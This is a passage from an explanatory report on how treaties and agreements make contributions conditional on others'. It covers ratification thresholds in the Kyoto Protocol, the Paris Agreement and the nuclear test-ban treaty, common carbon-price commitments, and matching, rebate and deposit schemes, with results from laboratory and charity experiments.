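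A participation threshold can ensure that everyone takes part without preventing free riding. Suppose the four parties in the example sign a contract that requires each to announce a contribution of its own choosing, and one announces 0 while the other three announce 10 each. The contract meets even the strictest threshold because all four have signed, but the party that gives nothing still ends with 22 and the others with 12.

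Because of the Paris threshold, governments knew that the reporting rules and five-yearly reviews would cover most of the world's emissions. Large emitters could also defend joining more easily at home, since none had to join alone. But the threshold was based on the emissions countries already had, not the cuts they promised. Negotiators who want a threshold to guarantee effort have to base it on effort, for example by letting the agreement take effect only when the pledged cuts reach a stated total. That requires a way of comparing pledges, which the Paris negotiators deliberately left loosely defined.

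The Paris Agreement's threshold also operated only once. A party may give notice to withdraw after three years and leave a year later. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* counts 194 remaining parties. The US withdrawals did not change the other parties' obligations. The agreement would continue even if enough countries left to take the total below 55 per cent. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to take effect. A party that wants to be released when others leave must negotiate a separate exit clause.

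The United States' refusal to take part in Kyoto in 2001 therefore nearly prevented the treaty from taking effect and gave other parties bargaining power, whereas its refusal after 2016 reduced what Paris could achieve but gave nobody a veto.

### The test ban: the cost of naming indispensable parties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these states are the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors.

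The list exists because a state that gives up testing while a rival continues may lose more than it gains, however many countries without reactors ratify. China, Russia and Britain especially wanted to include India, Pakistan and Israel. But the list gave each of the 44 states a veto. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 per cent. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance, the treaty would fail more than a third of the time.

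By September 2026, 188 states had signed the nuclear test-ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), published by an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing, up from eight in Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed; and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. In mid-November, Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026) still gave ratification by all 44 states as the condition for entry into force.

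Several of the missing states point to one another. Putin presented Russia's withdrawal as a response to the American failure to ratify. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry again named the United States among the countries responsible for the treaty's unclear prospects, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД оценил перспективы вступления в силу запрета на ядерные испытания* (2026). An older analysis by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, expected China to ratify if the United States did. Egypt wants all states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers to meet their disarmament duties under it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The list lets each of these states treat another's absence as a reason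 to wait, without bearing the blame alone.

The treaty has still done a good deal without being in force. Every state that has signed it has kept to the ban since signing, and its monitoring network, which is 90 per cent complete, detected all of North Korea's tests. But members can't yet demand on-site inspections, and the restraint depends on national policies that governments can reverse. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Russia's stated policy has itself been a conditional commitment since 2023, when Putin said that Russia would not test unless the United States did so first.

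Critics warned in 1996 that requiring all 44 states to ratify would endanger the treaty, and India blocked consensus on the text before it opened for signature. The clause's only remedy for delay is a conference, which can urge the missing states to ratify but can't bring the treaty into force without them. The CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action*, published by the body preparing to run the treaty, describes the fourteenth such meeting in September 2025.

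Requiring ratification by named parties can work. According to Kohnz, the international whaling convention required six ratifications, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. It was signed in 1946 and entered into force in 1948. Only five states were named, and they wanted the agreement.

### Comparing the three kinds of clause

Unlike the test ban, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons required ratification by any 50 countries. It entered into force in 2021. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are in the process of joining, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them. The treaty may still be useful to a country that wants to stigmatise the weapons, but it offers no protection to one that would disarm only if its rivals did.

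A threshold that counts only the number of ratifications works well when each member's action is worthwhile whoever else joins. Human rights treaties fit this description, because a government can stop mistreating its own citizens without waiting for its rivals. Treaty drafters seem to recognise this. Diallo (2014) coded 74 treaties for a student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, and found that only one of 21 human rights treaties required ratification by particular states or groups.

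| Clause | Protects against | How it fails | When the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Acting with too few partners | The treaty starts without the parties that matter, or waits for parties with no reason to hurry | When the important parties stay away from the talks or do not sign |
| Weighted share | Acting while most of the problem remains outside | One large refusal makes other parties pivotal, and they charge for joining | When a large party refuses, perhaps years after adoption |
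| Named parties | Acting while a particular rival stays free | One refusal blocks everything, and the named parties wait for one another | When a named party objects, sometimes before signature |

An early warning helps only if the parties can still respond to it. If the threshold is a headcount, the treaty may take effect on schedule, and governments can mistake this for success. A threshold based on weighted shares gives a more useful warning, because anyone with the table of shares can calculate the remaining margin after each refusal. In 1997, Kyoto's drafters could have removed the largest emitter from the table and seen that Russia would then hold a veto. They could have lowered the required share or settled Russia's terms before it became indispensable.

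A threshold that names the countries that must ratify gives the earliest warning that a treaty may not take effect, but it leaves the least room to respond unless the treaty provides a way around a refusal. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone required every country in the region to ratify, but let each country waive that requirement for itself. By 1969 the treaty was in force among the countries that had done so, while Brazil, which had ratified, did not waive the requirement until 1994. The waiver let willing countries start without forcing cautious ones to take the same risk, but it also meant that every holdout knew the others might go ahead without it.

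## What counts as an equal response: committing to one common measure

A participation threshold specifies who has to join, but the Paris Agreement shows that nearly everyone can join and still promise very little. A party that offers to act "if others do the same" also has to define "the same". This is hard when parties differ. For example, cutting emissions by 10 per cent could take very different amounts of effort in a country that burns mostly coal and one that runs on hydropower.

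*Price carbon*, a 2015 *Nature* article by MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, proposed a common commitment, meaning one rule or level on a single measure that binds all parties alike. In this case, it was a minimum price on carbon emissions. Each country would use taxes or tradable permits to raise its average price to the agreed minimum, and would keep the revenue. *Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) reprints the article alongside chapters in which other economists develop the idea and dispute parts of it.

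### Why one number might work

Reciprocity is easy between two parties, even if they exchange unlike things, such as a sink repair for $100. With many parties, each can say that somebody else should do more, so they need responses they can all compare.

Separate national targets do not give countries a common measure. According to Cramton and colleagues, the Kyoto negotiators suggested at least ten formulas for sharing out the cuts and agreed on none. The targets countries then chose ranged from an 8 per cent cut to a 10 per cent increase on 1990 levels. Even equal percentage targets would have been easy to meet for an economy that had shrunk since 1990 and hard for one that had grown. Under a single price, every country at least has the same number to meet.

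To set the common level, each party proposes a number, and the lowest proposal binds everyone. In the four-party example, when the common level rises by one unit, each party gives one more unit and gets back 1.6, because each of the four extra units returns 0.4 to every party. The party with the lowest proposal therefore gains 0.6 for each unit it adds, until another proposal becomes the lowest. Raising any other proposal changes nothing. No party can lose by proposing the maximum, so all four propose 10 and end with 16 each.

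With separate pledges, each party still does best by pledging nothing. Suppose one party offers 10 and the other three offer 3 each. With separate pledges, the party that offered 10 ends with 7.6 and the others with 14.6. Under the lowest-proposal rule, everyone gives 3 and ends with 11.8, so the party that offered 10 loses nothing by proposing more than the others.

Someone still has to make the parties do what they agreed. But enforcing separate pledges achieves little if the pledges are weak, just as policing speed limits would achieve little if drivers chose their own limits.

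The rule binds only those who join. A party can still get 22 by staying out while the other three give 10 each, so the agreement also needs a participation threshold.

### Weitzman's case for negotiating a price

In a chapter for Cramton and colleagues, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argues that a country negotiating its own emissions limit wants a loose one, because a tight limit raises its costs and mostly benefits others. A higher common price would also raise the country's costs, but it would make every other country cut emissions more. Weitzman calls this second effect a "countervailing force" against free riding.

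He imagines a world assembly that sets the price by majority vote, with votes weighted by population. In his model, the winning price is close to the best one for the world if the median benefit per person from extra cuts is close to the average benefit. If a minority would suffer far more from climate change than everyone else, the average would exceed the median and the assembly would set the price too low.

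A majority vote would stop one reluctant country from holding the price at zero, but countries would have to accept being outvoted, which Weitzman admits means giving up some sovereignty. He also admits that there is no conclusive argument for a price over quantities. His case rests partly on a judgment that countries can agree on one price more easily than on a separate quantity for each country.

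### What happens when one party loses

The lowest-proposal rule works in the four-party example because every party gains when the common level rises. Suppose instead that one party receives only 0.2 from each unit given. When all four give one more unit, that party gives up 1 and gets back only 0.8, so it proposes zero. Its proposal binds the other three, so everyone stays at 10.

The other three can pay it to agree. The table shows how the parties end up under different arrangements.

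| Arrangement | Each of the other three | Party with the 0.2 return |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 10 | 10 |
| All four give 10, with no side payment | 16 | 8 |
| All four give 10, and each of the three pays the fourth 1 | 15 | 11 |
| Only the three give 10 | 12 | 16 |

How much they have to pay depends on what they would do without the fourth party. If they would give nothing, any total payment above 2 is enough. If they would go ahead on their own, the fourth party could get 16 by staying out, so they would have to pay that party more than 8. They could still come out ahead, because a payment of 8 would leave each of them with about 13.3 instead of 12.

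The payment also has to grow with the common level. A party that receives 3 units regardless of the level will still propose zero. If it instead receives 0.3 for each unit of the common level, it gains a net 0.1 whenever the level rises by one, so it proposes the maximum.

Cramton and colleagues build this into a formula for a climate fund:

payment = *g* × excess emissions × carbon price.

A country's excess emissions are its emissions minus what it would emit at the world's average rate per person. Countries below the average have negative excess emissions, so they receive money, and the amount doubles if the carbon price doubles. The number *g* sets how generous the fund is. If *g* is too high, rich countries will propose a low carbon price to limit what they pay, and if it is too low, poor countries will propose a low price to limit their costs. Cramton and two co-authors suggest letting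 countries near the average choose *g*, as they would pay or receive little.

The other remedy, as with participation thresholds, is to leave out the parties that would refuse.

### Testing a uniform commitment in the laboratory

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested the idea on 500 people in Munich, playing in groups of four. In the main version, players differed in wealth and in what they gained from the project. According to the paper's supplement, they held 200, 120, 100 and 80 units, and each unit given to the project returned 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 to them respectively.

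Players first chose whether to take part in a negotiation. Those who did had three minutes to make and revise proposals under one of three sets of rules:

- **Separate pledges:** each participant committed only to an amount of its own choosing.
- **Tailored agreement:** participants proposed a separate amount for each of them, and the amounts became binding only if all participants accepted the same list.
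- **Uniform minimum:** each participant proposed one minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound all participants.

Everyone then chose how much to give. In the versions with enforcement, participants had to give at least the amount they had agreed to. Each person played five rounds under one set of rules, with new partners each round. The table shows contributions as a share of the amount that would have earned the group the most.

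| | Separate pledges | Tailored agreement | Uniform minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal players, enforced** | | | |
| Took part in the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Contributions | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| **Unequal players, not enforced** | | | |
| Took part in the negotiation | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Contributions | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| **Identical players, enforced** | | | |
| Took part in the negotiation | 83% | 74% | 63% |
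| Contributions | 41% | 58% | 57% |

When players were unequal and commitments were enforced, the uniform minimum raised nearly twice as much as either alternative. Tailored agreements were almost as ambitious when players reached them, but only 43 per cent of those negotiations succeeded. More time would probably not have helped much, since only 12.5 per cent of players in that version felt strongly that they had needed it. Separate pledges always produced some commitment, but participants promised an average of only 48 per cent of the best amount.

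Without enforcement, a purely selfish player would give nothing under any of the rules. Players still gave 52 per cent under the uniform minimum, although they had committed to 78 per cent. The 52 per cent was slightly more than players gave under separate pledges or tailored agreements with enforcement. Enforcement added 31 percentage points to contributions under the uniform minimum, but only 11 under separate pledges and 14 under tailored agreements. This supports the argument that enforcement achieves more when players commit to a common level.

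The results for identical players are harder to interpret. Schmidt and Ockenfels argue that tailored agreements caught up because identical players had an obvious list to agree on, with equal amounts for everyone. They conclude that the uniform minimum did better among unequal players mainly because those players had no such list. However, contributions under tailored agreements rose by only 10 points, while those under the uniform minimum fell by 26, and about half of the tailored negotiations still failed.

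Lower participation probably explains much of that fall. Each identical player got back 0.55 per unit, so any two could gain by acting without the others. In the unequal groups, five of the six possible pairs included someone with a return of 0.4, who would lose by acting with only one partner. People in the unequal groups were therefore more often pivotal, which gave them a stronger reason to take part.

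The experiment also leaves out the hardest case, in which some players do best if nobody contributes. Even the players with the lowest return got back 1.6 units when all four raised their contributions by one unit, so nobody had a selfish reason to propose zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise that some countries would have such a reason, and suggest starting with a club of major economies.

The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of a uniform level from the benefit of avoiding deadlock. The uniform rule always produced an agreement because the lowest proposal took effect automatically, whereas one refusal could block a tailored agreement. A drafter who needs different amounts from different parties could try to avoid deadlock by fixing each party's share first and letting the lowest proposal set the overall scale, but the parties would still have to agree on the shares.

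### Can governments cancel out a carbon price?

A country could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a tonne and cut its existing fuel taxes by the equivalent of $30. It would formally meet a $40 minimum but raise the price of fuel by only $10 a tonne. Subsidies for fossil fuels could have the same effect, but a cut in income tax would not, because it returns money to people without making fuel cheaper.

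Ian Parry, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, answers this objection in his chapter for Cramton and colleagues. He proposes an "effective carbon price" that combines carbon prices with other energy taxes and subsidies, weighted by how much each affects emissions. Inspectors would then see the $30 cut. He roughly estimates that in 2010 this price was above $40 a tonne in France, which taxed road fuel heavily, and below $10 in most of the other countries he examined.

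If the agreement set an effective price of $40 for everyone, those estimates imply that France could comply without doing anything new. Parry suggests requiring each country to raise its price by an agreed amount above its level in an earlier year. France would then get no credit for the taxes it already had. Either rule is defensible, but negotiators would have to choose one to define what the price required, so a price does not entirely avoid the arguments over baselines that troubled Kyoto.

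### Do equal prices treat poor countries fairly?

The same price per tonne can be a much heavier burden on a poor household than on a rich one. Supporters reply that each country keeps the revenue, so its only real cost is that of the cuts it makes. In an example from Cramton and colleagues, a price of $30 a tonne reduces a country's emissions from 1 billion tonnes to 0.8 billion. The government collects $24 billion, which it can return to its citizens. The cuts cost about $3 billion, because some are nearly free and none costs more than $30 a tonne.

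A fund would therefore have to cover closer to $3 billion than $24 billion. For all poor countries except China, Cramton and two co-authors give a high estimate of €36 billion a year at a price of €30 a tonne.

This reply brings back much of the complexity that a single number was supposed to remove. Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, French economists who also contributed a chapter, point out that countries would have to negotiate a transfer for each country as well as the price. The formula with *g* reduces the transfers to one more number, but only if countries accept the formula, which its inventors concede is too simple. Parry also doubts that rich countries would pay enough.

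He adds that equal prices may not be efficient, because burning fuel does more local harm in some countries than in others. He estimates that in 2010, reducing domestic harms such as air pollution and congestion would alone have justified a carbon price of $63 a tonne in China but only $12 in Australia. A minimum price deals with this better than a fixed one, since China could set a higher price without waiting for Australia.

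### Could the common measure be a quantity?

Reciprocity needs a common measure, but it does not have to be a price. The four-party example uses a quantity, the number of units given, and the lowest-proposal rule works well. Gollier and Tirole make the same point with 100 identical countries, which would choose the same cuts whether they voted on a single limit for emissions per person or on a price.

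When countries are unequal, an equal emissions limit per person would require rich countries to buy huge numbers of permits from poor ones, and an equal percentage cut would favor countries whose emissions were high in the base year. Weitzman argues that agreeing on quantities therefore requires two negotiations, one over the total and another over each country's share, in which every country wants a larger share.

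This comparison makes a common price look better than it is, because countries would also have to negotiate transfers under a price agreement. The stronger argument for a price is that less money is at stake. In the $30 example, the transfers would have to cover cuts costing about $3 billion, while permits for the remaining emissions would be worth $24 billion, and countries would fight over how to share them.

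Committing to quantities can also expose countries to large bills if forecasts are wrong. Cramton and colleagues take a 1999 forecast of China's emissions for 2008 to 2012 and calculate that a country given permits to match it would have ended up 29 billion short. They appear to have confused tonnes of carbon with tonnes of carbon dioxide, since the forecast as they quote it would put China's emissions below their 1990 level. With the units corrected, the shortfall is about 9 billion permits, which would still have cost around $270 billion at $30 each. Committing to a price avoids such bills but leaves the amount of emissions uncertain.

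### Choosing a usable measure

A drafter can put four questions to any proposed measure. The last column applies them to a minimum carbon price.

| Test | Question | A minimum carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Does the same number require a similar effort from every party? | Roughly, once the parties agree how to count existing taxes and subsidies |
| Observable | Can an outsider check it without relying on the party's word? | Partly: fuel prices are public, but total revenue needs an audit |
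| Hard to game | What is the cheapest way to improve the number without doing what the others want? | Cutting other fuel taxes or subsidising fuel |
| Close to what matters | If everyone meets it, how much of the problem goes away? | Uncertain, because emissions may fall more or less than expected |

The tests often conflict. Total emissions are closer to what matters than a price is, but equal limits on them require very unequal efforts. Parry's effective price is harder to game than a simple tax rate, but outsiders need far more data to check it.

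One rule that does well on all four criteria comes from the Swiss village of Törbel, an example Cramton and colleagues take from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. No villager could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The same rule bound every farmer, however many cows he had. Neighbours could count the animals, extra winter feed was costly to produce, and the number of cows determined how much grass they ate. Measures of emissions, weapons or AI capability rarely do as well on all four.

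If no measure passes every test, the drafter should give up the third test last. Parties can start with a rough measure at a low level and raise it as they learn more, as long as meeting it takes real effort. If they can meet it without effort, each will appear to reciprocate while free riding, and if the level is raised, they will only find better accounting tricks.

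## Scaling the response to what others give: matching and rebates

Parties that measure their contributions in the same units can each give more as the others give more, instead of all giving one fixed amount. Matching is a promise to add a set amount for every unit that another party gives. A rebate is a promise to return part of what a party has given. Both reduce what a party gives up for each unit it adds to the total, so they can lead even a party that cares only about its own result to give.

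In the four-party example, each unit costs its giver 1 and returns 0.4. If an outside sponsor adds *s* units to the project for every unit a party gives, the party's return becomes 0.4 × (1 + *s*), which exceeds its cost once *s* is above 1.5. If the sponsor instead pays back a share of each unit, the party's cost falls below 0.4 once the rebate is above 60 per cent. With a match of 1.5, a party pays 1 to put 2.5 units into the project, or 0.4 per unit, which is the same price as with a 60 per cent rebate. In both cases the sponsor pays for 60 per cent of the project.

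Countries rarely have a sponsor that rich, but they can match one another. If each of the other three parties adds *m* units for every unit the first one gives, its return is

0.4 × (1 + 3*m*),

which exceeds 1 once *m* is above 0.5.

### Announcing the rates first

Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, proposed a model of this kind of matching, which later work treats as a two-stage game. All parties first announce the rates at which they will match one another's contributions. Once the rates are known, each party chooses its direct contribution and makes the matching contributions it owes. Guttman predicts that identical parties with perfect information will provide the efficient amount without coercion.

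Suppose all four parties announce a matching rate of 0.6. Each unit given directly then adds 2.8 units to the project and returns 1.12 to its giver. If each party gives about 3.6 units directly and 6.4 in matches, all 40 units go into the project and each party ends with 16. A party that gives nothing directly keeps 3.6 more units, but the project shrinks by 10, so the party's return from it falls by 4.

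Here, a party loses by leaving the matching to others. If it offers no match, the other three attract only two matches each, their return falls to 0.88, and they stop giving directly. The party that refused can still give its own 10 units and collect three matches, but it ends with 11.2 instead of 16. Rates above 0.75 are too generous because two matches are then enough to make giving worthwhile, so a party may be able to withhold its own match and still benefit from a large project.

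However, nobody gains by being the only party to offer a match. To get the others to give, a lone matcher would have to offer a rate above 1.5, and would lose at least 0.5 on every unit they gave. In this example, matching therefore turns the free-rider problem into an assurance problem about the rates. The parties can solve it with the same clause as before, so that no rate binds until all four have announced one.

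### One-sided matches and the importance of a floor

In the four-party example each unit is worth the same as the last, so parties give everything or nothing. Usually, later cuts cost more than the first ones. *Matching as a Cure for Underprovision of Voluntary Public Good Supply* (Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke, 2011) uses a two-party example that allows for this. Each party's benefit is the number of units it keeps multiplied by the total in the project. The table uses twice the incomes in that example, so countries A and B have 12 units each.

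| Arrangement | A gives | B gives | Total | A's benefit | B's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Both match one for one | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| Only A matches, at 0.5 for every unit B gives | 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| Only A matches, at two-thirds for each unit B adds above 4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 74 | 68 |
| A gives 3 if B gives at least 9, and otherwise nothing | 3 | 9 | 12 | 108 | 36 |

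The countries reach the efficient total of 12 if both can commit to a matching rate. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) explains why. Suppose both start with a rate of 0.5. When A gives directly, B adds half as much again, so A pays 0.67 for each unit that reaches the project. When B gives and A matches, A pays only 0.33 per unit. A therefore raises its rate to get B to give more, and B does the same. They stop at one for one, where giving and matching both cost 0.5 per unit. Their prices then add up to 1, the full cost of a unit, which is the condition for an efficient total.

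If only A can commit, it raises its matching rate until it no longer wants to give anything directly. B gives 2 units more than it would without matching, but the total rises by only 1, and B ends up worse off. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) describes the same paradox, in which the match helps the donor and harms the recipient unless the parties add a commitment device.

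Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, concluded instead that a one-sided match benefits both parties. The results differ because Guttman's matcher keeps up its existing contribution and matches only increases, as in the fourth row. In the model by Boadway and colleagues, the match applies from the first unit and the matcher can cut what it was already giving. A does better under that version, so a country that receives an offer to match should ask whether the matcher will maintain its present effort.

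The last row shows a different kind of offer, a fixed sum if the other party gives at least a stated amount. Fundraisers use it too. *Essays on Public Good Contribution*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, models the "corporate challenge gift" and finds it efficient if the party setting the terms can commit to them. According to Boadway and colleagues, one committed country is enough to reach the efficient total, even with many countries, if the condition applies to the others' combined contributions. But the country making the offer takes the whole gain, and the size of that gain depends on what happens after a refusal. In the table, A can credibly threaten to give nothing. If a refusal would only return both countries to giving 4, A has to leave B with a benefit of 64, so B gives 6.7 and A gives 5.3.

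### Matching emissions cuts

Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2009), in *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit*, apply the two stages to pollution. Countries first announce matching rates, then choose their direct cuts, and may then trade the resulting emissions quotas so that the cuts happen where they cost least. They argue that this is efficient for any number of countries. Matching suits large groups because the rates offered to a country add up, whereas a country would have to reconcile separate take-it-or-leave-it payment offers from all the others.

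Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, found gaps in the proof. The proof also assumed that at least one country was emitting more than its own interest justified, so part of the improvement could have come without any agreement. They repaired the argument for two countries that start from self-interested emissions levels, showing that matching lowers both countries' emissions and leaves both better off. The case of many countries remains open, although they cite a simulation with six countries and regions in which a similar scheme reduced emissions substantially.

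Their agreement has the floor that protects B in the fourth row of the table. Countries match each other's cuts only below what each would have emitted without an agreement, and each promises not to emit more than that. A country that offers no match and makes no cuts therefore can't end up worse off. But negotiators have to settle what each country would have emitted anyway, which gives every country a reason to exaggerate its planned emissions. The floor binds only members, so outsiders could respond to the cuts by emitting more. Molina and colleagues therefore think all countries would probably have to sign.

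### When the parties are unequal

One-for-one matching worked in the table because the two countries had equal incomes. Suppose instead that A has 14 units and B has 10. A gives 7 directly, and B must match it with 7. The total rises to 14, above the efficient 12, and B's benefit falls to 42, from 64 without matching. Buchholz and colleagues find that this is typical. Unless the matching rates suit the distribution of income, some parties give nothing directly but have to match the others' contributions, and the project ends up too large. The total can be too small only if matching uses up a party's entire income.

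A party that can foresee this will stay out. *Matching in the Kolm Triangle* (Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke, 2019) shows that parties will join over a wider range of incomes than that in which everyone gives directly. In this example the range is still narrow, because B refuses once the incomes are further apart than about 12.6 and 11.4.

Adjusting the rates restores the efficient total but may leave B worse off than with no agreement. If A matches at 1.4 and B at 0.71, A gives 7 in all and B gives 5. B's benefit is then 60, less than the 64 it had with no agreement, when it gave only 2 and relied on A for the rest. Liu (2014), in *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms*, warns that matching may not benefit everyone and looks for conditions under which small matches do. A floor under A's existing contribution would help B. So would a cap on the total B can owe in matches, because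 without a cap the amount a party owes in matches depends entirely on what others decide.

Parties can also undo a match by changing what they give to something else. In the 2006 model by Boadway and colleagues, two countries contribute to one public good and then to a second. If both contribute to the second, matching on the first has no effect, because a country that paid more for the first good gives correspondingly less to the second. A match on emissions cuts could lose its effect in the same way if countries adjusted their climate aid afterwards.

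### Rewarding those who give more than average

The economist Josef Falkinger proposed a scheme in which the parties finance one another's rebates. A party that gives more than the average of the others receives a set amount for each unit of the difference, and a party that gives less pays the same amount per unit. Suppose the amount is 0.7 in the four-party example, and three parties give 10 while the fourth gives nothing. Without the scheme, the fourth would end with 22, but now it pays 7 and ends with 15. It would end with 16 if it gave 10 like the others, so it no longer gains by free riding.

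The payments always sum to zero, and if everyone gives the same amount, no money changes hands. A sponsor offering the equivalent of a 60 per cent rebate would have to provide 24 units to support the same project. But Falkinger's scheme needs an authority that can collect from parties that give too little, and a party that can refuse to pay will do so. The scheme also has to allow for differences in size. A party with only 5 units that gave all of them would still owe 3.5 if the others had given 10 each. Unequal parties could compare the shares of income they give instead of the amounts.

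### What laboratory groups did

*Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* (Bracht, Figuières and Ratto, 2004) tested both ideas on 84 people. They played in fixed pairs for 20 rounds without a scheme and 20 with one. Each player divided 50 points between a private account and a shared one, and the private account paid less for each additional point. The efficient total was 40 points per pair, while two selfish players would have given 20.

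In one version, each player first offered to refund a share of the partner's contributions. A 50 per cent refund lowers the partner's price of contributing as much as a one-for-one match does. The other two versions used Falkinger's scheme, one at a low rate and one at a high rate.

| Scheme | Last five rounds without the scheme | Last five rounds with it | Prediction for selfish players with it |
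|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual refunds | 24.4 | 31.7 | 40 |
| Falkinger's scheme, rate 1/3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30 |
| Falkinger's scheme, rate 9/19 | 23.0 | 39.0 | 38 |

Mutual refunds raised giving, but closed less than half the gap between the earlier level and the efficient one. The difference from the same rounds without refunds was statistically significant only in the last five rounds. Participants found the refunds harder to understand because they had to predict how an offer would change their partner's next decision. By the end, results under Falkinger's scheme were very close to those predicted, although pairs at the higher rate began by giving 52 points, well above the efficient total.

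All pairs first played without a scheme, and contributions started high and then fell in every part of the experiment. Some of the jump when a scheme began may therefore have come from the fresh start, which would affect the last five rounds less.

Other experiments favour these schemes. Falkinger, Fehr and Gaechter, in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, report large, immediate gains in many settings. Bracht and colleagues cite a test by Andreoni and Varian using the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. When players could offer to pay for each other's cooperation, the share who cooperated rose from one third to two thirds. Guttman, in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, found that players' contributions tended to rise together, as his theory predicts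 and the conventional theory does not.

In the two-stage tests, however, the experimenter's software collected every payment that players had offered. The tests therefore show whether people make and respond to such offers, but not whether they would pay voluntarily.

### What donors to charity did

Charities provide far more evidence about matches from an outside sponsor. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which an American political charity wrote to more than 50,000 past donors. A random third received an ordinary appeal, while the other letters offered a match of $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. Offering a match raised the share of people who gave by 22 per cent and the money received per letter by 19 per cent, not counting the match itself. But the larger matches did no better than the $1 match, even though getting a dollar to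 the charity costs the donor only 25 cents with a $3 match, compared with 50 cents with a $1 match.

If donors had responded mainly to price, the larger matches should have raised more. The offer probably worked in other ways, such as by suggesting that a serious donor had confidence in the charity or by giving people a reason to act now.

Eckel and Grossman (2003), in *Rebate Versus Matching*, had people in a laboratory divide money between themselves and a charity, and found that charities received substantially more under a match than under a rebate that set the same price of giving. Part of the gap came from the design. A person with $10 and a 60 per cent rebate can send the charity at most $10, because the rebate arrives later, while the equivalent match lets them send $25. When experimenters let people give out of the rebate they are due, the gap is much smaller, and people respond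 equally to a change in price under both.

This evidence supports making an offer simple and visible, and casts doubt on whether doubling a match will double the response. But we can infer little from it about the match rate a state would need. Past donors already wanted to give, whereas a selfish party in the four-party example gives nothing until the match passes 1.5 and then gives everything. Only about 2 per cent of the letters in Karlan and List's experiment brought in a gift, which can be enough for a charity but is too low for a treaty. Governments can also pay analysts to work out what a match is worth to them, which probably makes them more sensitive to the match rate than people opening their mail.

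### Who would honour a match once it falls due

A charity's sponsor usually wants to give the money and has it ready, but a country that has promised to match another's cuts must make its own after the other has already acted, when it may gain by defaulting. In the four-party example with rates of 0.6, each party owes about 6.4 units in matches. A party that defaults keeps those units and loses only 0.4 on each, a gain of about 3.9.

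Guttman raised this objection to his own model. He answered that the parties deal with one another indefinitely, and nobody will believe a defaulter's next offer. If the others stopped cooperating, the defaulter would gain 3.9 once and lose 6 in every later round. Guttman accepted this argument but did not build it into the model, and Barrett's work on treaties suggests that the argument is weaker for large groups.

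Molina and colleagues acknowledge that if both countries can break their promises, the announced rates are "cheap talk" and emissions return to their original level. They rely on the custom that treaties are binding, and expect countries to be more willing to keep conditional promises they chose themselves. Boadway and colleagues are more doubtful, citing broken aid pledges and Kyoto commitments. They cannot say what determines which countries can commit.

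One remedy is to collect a deposit beforehand. Boadway and colleagues describe proposals by Gersbach and Winkler (2007) and by Gerber and Wichardt (2009) in which countries pay a neutral institution. It refunds at least part of the money if they make the contributions they intended, and can keep the money if they don't. In the four-party example, giving a unit costs a party 0.6 after its own return, so a deposit slightly above 0.6 per promised unit is enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile. The deposit works whether the party promised a fixed amount or a match, provided the institution can tell whether the party has delivered.

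But deposits tie up money. If a party with 10 units deposits 3.75, it has 6.25 left to give, and the deposit is only just enough to secure a promise of 6.25. Poor countries would find this hardest. Countries also have to agree beforehand on the total cut and how to share it, which matching was supposed to make unnecessary. And a country can free ride by never paying a deposit, so the institution should return all the money unless enough countries pay in.

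## Letting each party state its own condition, and moving in small steps

Participation thresholds, common measures and deposits all require the parties to agree on shared terms before anyone acts. Two other designs need less agreement. In one, each party states its own condition, and a fixed rule determines who has to contribute. In the other, the parties divide their promises into small steps, and each takes the next step only if the others took the previous one.

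### Finding the promises that fit together

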